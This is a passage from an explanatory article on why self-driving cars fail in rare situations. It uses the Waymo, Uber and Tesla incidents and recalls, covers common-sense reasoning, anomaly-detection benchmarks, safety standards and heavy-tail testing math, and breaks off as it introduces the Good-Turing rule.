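AutoSpies concludes that the car "forgot" the officer, and TecnoAndroid says much the same. The car may have done so, dropping the officer from its list of nearby objects once cross traffic blocked its view. It may instead have kept the officer on the list but let the instruction expire when it could no longer see the gesture. Or it may have treated the raised hand like a stop sign, which requires a driver to stop and then go when the way is clear. This last explanation fits the behavior well, since the car stopped at the line, waited for cross traffic and moved off.

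The three explanations require different repairs, but none involves a detection failure. The car had detected the officer and obeyed. Afterwards, other vehicles blocked the officer from the view of all the car's cameras and lidar.

### What a driver would have known

A driver waiting at that line would have drawn on several kinds of knowledge, probably without noticing.

The most basic thing a car must understand is that hidden things still exist. Infants learn early that a toy under a blanket is still there, and a driver knows that an officer behind a passing truck is still standing in the road. In Austin the software also had to remember the officer's instruction, which is harder because an instruction has no position or speed to track. A car must also put what it sees ahead of what it remembers when the two conflict. In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company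 that has since closed, ran into the back of a bendy bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained that its car had seen the front half of the bus earlier and then lost sight of it behind the rear half. The software kept predicting the motion of the whole bus from the hidden front half and gave too little weight to the rear half, which was braking in plain view.

Drivers also know what surfaces and objects make possible, which psychologists call affordances. A truck can climb a curb that stops a wheelchair. In Austin, the large obstruction allowed another car to approach unseen, so seeing no cars at the junction was poor evidence that there were none. Waymo's flood recall involved a road surface. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The software could detect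 the water but still make the wrong decision about driving through it.

Cause and effect mattered in Austin because an officer was directing the traffic. After the last car in a stream passes, a driver who knows why the stream was moving expects the officer to send more cars, or to stop that side and let the driver's side go, while a driver who sees only a gap may take it as a chance to go. An earlier Waymo recall also involved cause and effect, but the cause was mechanical. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Waymo (2024) traced the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. A vehicle's heading is normally an excellent guide to where it will go, but the pickup's heading didn't show this because the tow truck determined its path.

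San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 called for the same kind of inference across a whole city. Waymo's cars know how to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the requests piled up until cars were blocking junctions. Brooks sees the confirmation requests as a leftover from early testing that Waymo should have removed before it expanded. But the cars also failed to make an inference that a person would make after seeing a street of dark windows and dead signals, which is that the power is out and the next light will be dark too. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about outages, so that they don't have to infer an outage from the scene.

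In Austin, understanding other people's intentions mattered most for predicting the driver coming the other way. An officer had waved that driver into the junction, and the driver presumably believed the officer was holding everyone else. To predict the move, the Waymo car would have had to take into account what the other driver had been told. Standard prediction software extrapolates from the positions and speeds of visible vehicles, and it had little data here because the other car was out of sight until late.

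A car can't work out who has authority over traffic from physics alone, because authority is a matter of convention. An officer's hand overrides a green light, but a pedestrian's raised hand generally doesn't, and a construction worker's authority extends only to the work site. Authority also varies in how long it lasts. A driver must stop once at a stop sign, but must obey an officer's signal until an officer changes it. A car can get the duration wrong, as Waymo's cars have with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights were off.

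Finally, a driver compares the consequences of different choices. The Waymo car could have waited another ten seconds and lost only that time. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait. Moving off is then the better choice only if the chance of a crash is below one in 10,000, and at a half-hidden junction under police control the chance is higher than that. Mistakes in this comparison produce priority failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards as one possible reason why Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones.

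A car could have avoided the Austin crash without all this knowledge by following one rule: after an officer signals stop, stay until an officer signals go. But under that rule, the car would stay stopped forever if the officer finished the shift and drove away. An engineer can add an exception for departing officers, then one for officers who turn to help a pedestrian, and so on. A person doesn't need a list of exceptions because they know what the officer is there to do. Marcus and Davis disagree with LeCun about whether software could have that knowledge, and in what form.

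Raichelgauz suggests measuring progress without waiting for crashes. During ordinary drives, engineers could check whether a car slows beside a parked truck that may hide pedestrians, or expects a driver who is edging forward to pull out. Raichelgauz runs Autobrains, a company that develops driving AI, and so has an interest in making common sense a selling point. The idea is still good, because a car could pass a parked truck at full speed a thousand times without crashing, and these checks would show the gap in its knowledge that its crash record misses.

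### Reasoning with explicit rules

One research tradition writes the missing knowledge down. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019) apply it to hidden road users in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*. In their main example, a car ahead turns right and hides a cyclist, who later reappears. A tracker that relies only on what it sees may delete the cyclist and then register a new one. Their system works as follows:

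1. Neural networks detect the cars, people and cyclists in each video frame.
2. A motion filter predicts where each object already being followed should appear next.
3. A logic program matches the detections to the predictions. Where something doesn't match, it proposes an event that would explain the difference: the object left the scene, went behind another object, or is in view but the detector missed it.
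4. A solver chooses the set of explanations with the lowest total cost.

This is abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. If the solver infers that the cyclist went behind the car, the system keeps the cyclist in its account of the scene and can warn that the cyclist may emerge from there.

On KITTI, a standard set of driving videos, the added reasoning raised a common score for tracking accuracy from about 46 to 50 percent for cars and from 29 to 33 percent for pedestrians. These gains are useful, but the starting scores were low, and most of the remaining errors come from the detectors. The solver can also be too slow. It kept up with live video when it followed around ten objects but fell far behind with fifty, and a busy junction can easily contain that many. Detectors and computers have since become faster, but the number of possible explanations still grows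 quickly with the number of objects.

The logic underneath, known as the event calculus, suits the Austin junction well. It treats a state of affairs as lasting until some event ends it. Applied to the officer's signal, it would give a rule like this:

stop holds at time t if an officer signaled stop at some earlier time t₀, and the system knows of no release between t₀ and t.

The rule doesn't depend on whether the car can see the officer, so a passing truck changes nothing. The phrase "knows of no release" matters, though, because the officer might wave the car on while the truck is in the way. The car would then wait for a signal it had already missed. This mistake is at least safe, and it lasts only until the officer gestures again.

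Kothawade and colleagues (2021) take rules further in *AUTO-DISCERN*, a system that uses logic to make the driving decision itself. Networks turn the sensor data into statements, such as "the light is green" or "a pedestrian is in the crosswalk", and rules describe when to brake, accelerate, turn or change lanes. Many of the rules are defaults with exceptions, such as "go on green unless something prevents it". To decide whether to brake, the program works backwards from that action and looks for facts that would justify it. Engineers can read the chain of facts it finds as an explanation. After a crash like the one in Austin, they could look up which rule let the car proceed instead of guessing among three explanations.

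The AUTO-DISCERN paper claims that the system's decisions will always be correct if its model of driving and its inputs are correct. Rare hazards are mostly a problem because those conditions can fail. If a neural network labels a police officer as a pedestrian, the logic will draw a valid conclusion about a pedestrian. Someone must also write rules for the exceptions, so some of the work of covering rare cases moves from the training data to the rules.

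The tail should be shorter with rules, because a rule about officers applies at every junction, in any weather and behind any truck, whereas a network may need examples of many such combinations. But no one can know how many exceptions driving rules need until they are tested in real traffic, and neither system has controlled a fleet of cars on public roads.

### Learning to predict what matters

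Under LeCun's 2022 proposal, a network would learn how the world behaves without hand-written rules, mainly by watching it, as infants do, and constantly trying to predict what comes next. But most of what comes next is unpredictable and irrelevant, so a network that must predict every pixel of a street video will use much of its capacity on details like fluttering leaves.

LeCun's answer is to predict a summary of the future in place of the future image. The design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and y the video of what happens next. An encoder turns each into a list of numbers, s(x) and s(y), and a predictor tries to get from one to the other:

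error = distance between s(y) and Pred(s(x), z)

The extra variable z represents whatever x doesn't determine, in this case whether the car takes the left or the right branch. Training reduces the prediction error. Since neither summary has to reproduce the image, the encoder can omit the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. But it could also make prediction trivially perfect by giving every video the same summary, so the training method has to keep the summaries informative.

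To act, the system proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the summaries that would follow, and has a separate cost module score them. It then adjusts the actions until the predicted cost is low. The car in Austin needed to compare its choices in this way, by predicting what would follow if it went or waited.

LeCun's former colleagues at Meta have since tested parts of the idea in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido et al., 2025). They ran a JEPA on pairs of short clips, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object passes behind a screen and never comes out. They scored the network as correct when its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. It was correct 98 percent of the time on one standard set of clips, though it had not been taught any physics. Networks that predicted pixels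 did little better than chance, as did the language models in the study. This is strong evidence against the view that networks can learn only surface regularities, and it bears directly on whether they can learn that hidden objects still exist.

The same network scored only 62 and 66 percent on two other sets, where guessing would give 50. It had particular trouble when the answer depended on something from an earlier clip, because its memory covered only a few seconds. An officer can easily disappear behind a line of trucks for longer than that. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes, on which the models of the time were mostly close to chance while people were nearly perfect.

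The main result on action so far comes from robot arms. Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Using this network, a robot arm picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were not in the training data, with a success rate of roughly 65 to 80 percent, depending on the object. Needing only 62 hours of robot data is impressive and supports LeCun's point about the teenager. But planning took about 16 seconds per action, which is acceptable for moving a cup on a table but far too slow for a car at a junction.

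Researchers have begun to adapt the method to driving. *AD-L-JEPA* (2025) hides parts of a lidar scan and trains a network to predict summaries of the missing parts, which then helps it detect objects. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) pretrains on driving video and improves on earlier planners in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths over the next four seconds of recorded traffic. These results cover only object detection and short-term planning, so they don't show whether a car can remember an instruction.

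One reason to doubt that prediction alone would have kept the car in Austin at the line is that the network is free to drop details. A raised hand, much like a leaf, covers very few pixels and is hard to predict, so a network may discard it unless raised hands often help to predict what traffic does next. They do help when an officer is directing traffic, but such scenes are rare in most video collections.

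The other is that predicting what will happen doesn't settle what a car ought to do when someone with authority gives an order. A network trained on enough footage of junctions might learn that cars usually stay put after an officer raises a hand, and it could use this to forecast what other drivers will do. But the cost module determines whether its own car must stay put, and in LeCun's design that module is partly fixed by engineers and partly learned. Someone still has to make the module rank an officer's signal above a clear road, and specify for how long.

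## The case for stopping safely when the scene is unfamiliar

A car that can't work out how long an officer's order lasts could still wait and ask a person. Supporters of the third position rely on this kind of fallback. They accept that the software will fail in some scenes and try to make those failures harmless. The company keeps its cars out of conditions they handle badly. If a car still meets a scene it can't handle, it should recognize that, then slow down, stop somewhere safe or call for help.

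Waymo already does much of this. In November 2026 it took its cars off the streets of the San Francisco Bay Area before a forecast storm. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes a post by the company: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads."

Stopping safely is an attractive approach because a car needs less knowledge to be cautious than to understand what is happening. Koopman slowed down for the dog in the road before working out that it was on a leash. But the software has to detect that a scene is unfamiliar and then respond safely, and both are harder than they sound.

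### Safety standards for unknown hazards

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a dead sensor. A driverless car can be free of faults and still drive right beside a burning vehicle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures under the term "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk from a system that works as designed when the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the software.

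The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Each combination calls for different work:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Improve the design or narrow the operating conditions, then test again | Search for these scenarios and estimate how much risk remains |
| **Not hazardous** | Confirm that the car handles them | No action needed, though the search will turn some up |

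Engineers look for the triggering conditions of known hazards, such as a low sun that washes out the camera image. They rely on long test drives and randomized simulation for unknown hazards, and compare the estimated remaining risk with a limit they set beforehand. ISO 21448 requires a developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small, not to find every unknown hazard. That is sensible, but it still requires estimating the risk from scenes that nobody has seen.

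UL 4600, a US standard from 2020 whose drafting Koopman led, instead requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for every claim. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the developer has to consider, but it sets no pass mark. It also requires measurements after release that would expose a false claim. For example, if a safety case claims that the cars stop before deep water, the company could count how often a car drives into it, and a single instance would show that the argument needs correcting. Federal law doesn't make either standard compulsory.

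### An independent check on the planned path

A car can also run a second program that checks each path the main planning software proposes and blocks any path that breaks certain limits. This checker can be much simpler than the planner, because confirming that a path keeps a safe distance is easier than finding a good path through traffic.

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, shows how such a check can work. It gives this minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

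d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the car's own speed and v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can (b₂) while the car behind accelerates at a for its response time ρ and then brakes fairly gently (b₁). Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 meters per second, about 45 mph, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 meters per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 40 meters. If the planner proposes a path that would bring the car closer than that, the checker rejects it and the car brakes.

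Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. The company treats it as a "hard backstop" and says it would not scale up without one.

This kind of checker is well suited to priority failures, because it can overrule a planner that gives up a safe distance to keep the ride smooth. It helps less when the description of the scene is wrong. The formula needs a value for v₂, which it lacks if perception missed the vehicle ahead. A path through the empty lane next to the burning vehicle keeps every required distance and breaks no traffic law, so the checker would allow it. Waymo doesn't say in its post whether its validation layer has its own perception software. If the layer uses the planner's perception, it will have the same perception errors.

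### How a network can score unfamiliarity

Researchers have developed several ways for software to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. A loose horse on the road, for example, would be unfamiliar to a network that can recognize only cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the usual street background.

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. The network computes a number z for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities:

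p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the highest probability. If the horse comes out as 40 percent cyclist, 35 percent pedestrian and 25 percent car, the score is 0.6, which is high. But the probabilities always add up to 1, with no share left for "none of these", so the horse may instead come out as 95 percent cyclist, which gives a score of 0.05, too low to flag it as unfamiliar.

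Another method looks inside the network, where each part of the image becomes a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average features μ(k) of each known category and how much they vary, which a matrix Σ describes. For a new object with features f, they compute the distance to the nearest category:

D² = min over k of (f − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(k))

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary. The horse should land far from every known category, but it may not if the network learned only what separates people from vehicles and dropped the features that make a horse recognizable.

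Reconstruction methods redraw the scene and compare the result with the camera image. In a version by Lis and colleagues (2019), one network labels every pixel and a second generates an image of the street from those labels alone. If the first network labels a horse "road", the second draws asphalt in its place, and the difference between the two images reveals the horse. A shadow or a reflection can also produce a difference.

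The last method uses lidar or an occupancy network to detect anything that sticks up from the road, including the horse, without measuring how strange it is. This is probably the most dependable of the four methods for objects a car could hit. It is no help with an officer's gesture, and little help with floodwater, which lies flat.

### What the road-anomaly benchmarks test

Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, was among the first public tests of such methods. One part pastes foreign objects into ordinary street images, and another uses real photographs of small items on the road, such as boxes and toys. The organizers run each entrant's software on hidden images, which makes it hard to tune a method to the test. Methods generally score higher on the pasted objects than on the real ones, perhaps because pasting leaves traces.

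SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images. Its anomaly track has 100 test images with anomalies anywhere in view, including animals and unusual vehicles. Its obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, some at night or in snow. The software being tested gives every pixel an unfamiliarity score and flags those above a threshold. The main measure, average precision, is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, averaged over all thresholds. A second measure counts the ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous pixels.

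Simple confidence had an average precision of about 28 percent on the anomaly track, with false alarms on about 72 percent of ordinary pixels. By 2024, a method by Delić, Grcić and Šegvić had reached an average precision of about 96 percent, with false alarms on about 2 percent of ordinary pixels. That is a large gain in three years, and it leaves later methods little room to improve on this measure.

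Part of the gain came from showing networks foreign objects during training, usually pasted in from other image collections. The networks learned what out-of-place objects tend to look like, and this carried over to objects they hadn't seen. So software can detect things its developers haven't listed.

The scores are still weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on the road. Two percent of a two-million-pixel image is 40,000 pixels, enough to form a false obstacle 200 pixels wide and 200 high. The organizers also chose the 100 images because they contain something odd, whereas a car on an ordinary trip may go for hours without meeting anything odd.

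CODA (Li and colleagues, 2022) tests standard object detectors instead of unfamiliarity scores. Its 1,500 scenes come from three driving datasets and contain about four unusual objects each. To find these objects, the researchers grouped lidar points that stood above the ground, removed the groups that a camera network identified as something familiar, and had people check the rest. Detectors trained on large driving datasets found very few of the objects. None scored above 12.8 percent on average recall, which measures how many objects a detector finds and how closely its boxes fit them. The detectors tested are now old, but CODA is still good evidence for the obstacle method, because lidar picked out objects that the detectors missed.

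All three benchmarks test whether software notices a strange object. None would score software on noticing that a construction worker's stop sign is on a loose pole, because the worker, the pole and the sign are all familiar. A monitor with perfect scores on all three could still fail to raise an alarm at the Austin junction, where the car had detected the officer but misjudged how long the order lasted.

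### From false alarms to the crash in Tempe

A monitor can classify 99.99 percent of ordinary images correctly and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose a car checks ten images a second during a 20-minute ride, for a total of 12,000 images. At one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary images, a car that stopped at every alarm would make an average of 1.2 needless stops per ride.

With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, about one ride in 80 would have a needless stop. Over Waymo's half a million rides a week, that is about 6,000 needless stops. If a scene that is too hard for the car turns up once in 1,000 rides, the monitor gives about twelve false alarms for each correct alarm.

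Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but false alarms tend to repeat, because a reflection that triggers one is still there a tenth of a second later. Three in a row will therefore happen more often than once in a trillion images, which would be the rate if each image had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. A better remedy is to match the response to the strength of the alarm. Slowing from 40 to 30 mph shortens the braking distance by about 44 percent and delays the rider by a few seconds, so a car can do it often.

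Stopping can also be dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. It isn't clear why they stopped, but a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard whatever the reason.

Fear of false alarms contributed to the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a human operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

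1. At 5.6 seconds before impact, radar detected Herzberg, and the software labeled her a vehicle. The car was traveling at about 44 mph.
2. From 5.2 to 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other".
3. At 2.6 seconds the label became "bicycle", at 1.5 seconds "other", and at 1.2 seconds "bicycle" again. By then she was directly in the car's path.
4. For the next second the software deliberately held back from emergency braking.
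5. At 0.2 seconds it began to slow the car and sounded an alert.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had built in the one-second delay because the software often detected dangers that weren't there, and the company didn't want the car to brake violently for them. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay.

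The car registered Herzberg for more than five seconds, so the failure was mainly one of interpretation. The software could also have detected that failure without any extra network, because a label that keeps changing is a sign that the software can't identify the object. The car was about 110 meters away when it first detected her. Braking at less than 2 meters per second squared, which most passengers would find gentle, would have stopped it in time. A rule such as "slow down for anything in or near the road whose label keeps changing" might have saved her life without anyone having listed "woman pushing a bicycle" as a hazard. This is the best single example in favor of the third position.

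### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, includes a monitor of this kind. The driver remains responsible, and the monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether it does so.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that can lead to a recall. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

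It makes sense that the monitor and the object detector fail together, since they depend on the same cameras. Glare that hides a car can also hide any sign that the detector missed something. Radar could provide that evidence, but Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021.

Tesla introduced the monitor as part of that change. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which is a poor result for a repair designed for such crashes.

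The case is still open. When NHTSA (2026) opened the new stage, it said it would assess whether the system can warn a driver early enough to respond. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, with a reply due on August 12. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how often the monitor is right, misses poor visibility or raises a false alarm. It also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards, and about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. By October 2026, the inquiry covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

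We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the warning came in time. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for such crashes. But glare and fog are ordinary conditions, and a monitor that sometimes misses them is unlikely to be dependable in stranger ones.

### Slowing down and driving into the water

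A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still fail to stop for it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

So the car noticed the water but didn't respond adequately. Slowing down is a good reaction to most kinds of uncertainty because it gives the car more time and makes any impact milder, but it does little against moving water. The filing gives no cause. The car may have judged the water shallower than it was (an interpretation failure), or judged the depth correctly but given that danger too little weight compared with the danger of stopping on a fairly fast road (a priority failure).

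The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It also recalled all 3,791 vehicles. These measures changed the operating conditions but not how the cars responded to water. On May 11, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that the final remedy was still under development.

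Later that month, a sudden storm hit Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a Waymo car carrying one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church parking lot, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it took the more flooded of two lanes under a bridge, and a remote worker had to back it out again. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took two and a half hours.

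Waymo told the newspaper that its flood precautions were in place but that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. The company also uses other weather data, but none of it kept the cars off those streets. It didn't answer a question about what a car would do if a water main broke, which no weather forecast would predict. The Atlanta cases may not repeat the recalled defect, which concerned faster roads. But they show the weakness of relying on limits to operating conditions, because when the forecast fails, the car can handle a flood no better than it could before those limits were added.

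Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo then suspended service in six cities. Service resumed for San Antonio riders in September. By then, Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust its route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo also told KSAT that it had audited flood-prone areas (*Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?*, 2026).

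The next big test came in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, when the city center had its wettest November 18 since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet. Even so, the mayor said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Remote staff took half an hour to move one of them to the right-hand lane. The company suspended service at about 11 a.m.

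*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a self-driving car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, as the San Antonio car should have done. But it stopped in one of the few lanes other drivers could still use, and traffic backed up behind it. Human drivers also had trouble that morning, and firefighters rescued two people who were stuck in their cars in floodwater.

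The floods suggest that a car can't fall back on a standard safe response without understanding the scene. Slowing down was wrong in San Antonio, pulling over was wrong in the Atlanta parking lot, and on Oak Street the car chose a bad place to stop. A good response depends on the hazard and on what other road users need, so choosing one takes some understanding of the scene, though less than driving through it would. For the same reason, stopping is a weaker option on freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

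Suspending service before a storm avoids the problem altogether, and a taxi company can reasonably do this a few days a year. But it works only for hazards that someone predicts.

### When every car asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but their requests for confirmation arrived faster than remote staff could answer them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

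When cars stop and wait for staff to answer their requests for help, the system can jam quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and its staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every ten minutes, so requests start at 100 a minute. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still moving, since they make 40 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. The other 600 stand in the street, each waiting about 15 minutes for an answer.

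If the cars asked half as often, only 200 would be stopped at any moment and the wait would fall to five minutes. Waymo's remedy of sending the cars information about power cuts works this way, by letting them cross with fewer requests. It was probably the right choice, but it relies more on the software's judgment, which the requests were meant to check. Remote agents also make mistakes, and one gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

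Remote assistance works best when cars get into trouble at different times for unrelated reasons, but floods, power cuts and earthquakes get many cars into trouble at once. The cars can also block each other. According to a post at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some stalled Waymo cars, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

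The connection may also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of stopped cars could get in the way during a natural disaster. In the November 2026 flood, a Waymo passenger whose car had pulled over more than ten times could no longer reach customer support, though that is a different service from the one that advises the cars. Without contact, a car must choose on its own whether to wait at the junction, drive through it before stopping, or look for a place to park, and it has to interpret the scene well enough to determine which option is safe.

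## How many kinds of rare hazard are there?

How often a car has to stop and ask for help depends on how many unfixed hazards remain. If there are a few hundred kinds of rare hazard, a large fleet will soon meet nearly all of them, but if there are millions, engineers could fix one every day for years and the cars would hardly get safer. Koopman has long suspected the latter. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process may never reach acceptable safety if the long tail is heavy, meaning that much of the risk comes from the rarest types of hazard.

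### Two worlds with the same risk

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers would see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck they would fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, engineers would see only about 1 percent of them in the same billion miles. After they fixed those, the car would still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

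Two imaginary worlds with slightly more frequent hazards make the argument easier to explore. World A has 100 types of hazard, each occurring once per million miles. World B has a million types, each occurring once per ten billion miles. A car in either world meets a hazard every 10,000 miles on average, so nobody could use the overall rate to tell the worlds apart.

Suppose engineers permanently fix each type the first time a car meets it. If a type occurs r times per mile, the chance that the fleet still hasn't met it after m miles is e^(−rm), which is also the share of the original risk that remains. After ten million miles, that share is about 0.005 percent in world A and 99.9 percent in world B. The fleet has met about 1,000 hazards in each world, but about 900 of them were repeats in world A, while almost all were new in world B.

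The calculation so far assumes that each fix covers a single type of hazard. If each fix in world B covers a group of 1,000 related types, the fleet meets each group once per ten million miles, and the share of risk left after ten million miles drops to e⁻¹, or 37 percent. The table shows other group sizes and includes a column for Waymo's 271 million miles.

| Types in world B that one fix covers | Risk left after 10 million miles | Risk left after 271 million miles |
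|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% |
| 100 | 90% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Almost none |

Most of the dispute is therefore about how far each fix generalizes. Fixing failures as they are found may be reasonable even if there are a million types of hazard, provided each fix covers a thousand of them. If each fix works only for the scene that prompted it, the method is doubtful even with far fewer types.

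### Why "infinite" doesn't settle it

Koopman now writes that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes, mostly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. One of his examples is a student at a street corner with a stop sign printed on a backpack. He is right about the number of combinations, since 30 yes-or-no features of a scene already give about a billion. But most combinations don't call for different driving, and even an infinite list of edge cases can have a light tail, meaning that the rarest ones together seldom occur.

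Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that, under mild conditions, the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure falls toward zero as testing goes on, even if the list of possible failures is infinite. The theorem doesn't give the rate of decline, which depends on how many rare kinds of failure there are and how likely each one is.

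Suppose there are infinitely many types of rare hazard, each half as common as the one before. After 1,000 encounters, about 0.14 percent of future encounters would involve an unseen type, and cutting that share to a tenth would take ten times as many encounters. If the frequency of the k-th type instead falls as 1/k², the unseen share after 1,000 encounters is about 2 percent, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. If the frequency falls as 1/k^1.25, the same cut takes 100,000 times as many. Whether each further tenfold reduction in failures is practical depends on numbers like this exponent, and nobody has published a measurement of it for road hazards.

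In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a power law with only one or two parameters fits the rare extremes of both human and automated driving. That should help simulators produce realistic collision rates. But the law describes how far drivers stray from normal behavior, so we can infer little from it about how many types of hazard there are. Koopman was right to include the question mark when he labeled the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" on his slide.

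The real world is probably a mixture of the two. If half the risk came from hazards like those in world A and half from hazards like those in world B, fixing failures over ten million miles of driving would halve the failure rate, and then progress would almost stop. Koopman calls this a ceiling. A company would see fast early gains and might reasonably expect them to continue, so a falling crash rate like Waymo's is weak evidence about the hazards that remain.

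### Estimating what nobody has seen

A fleet can estimate the unseen share without knowing how many types exist. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing rule is:

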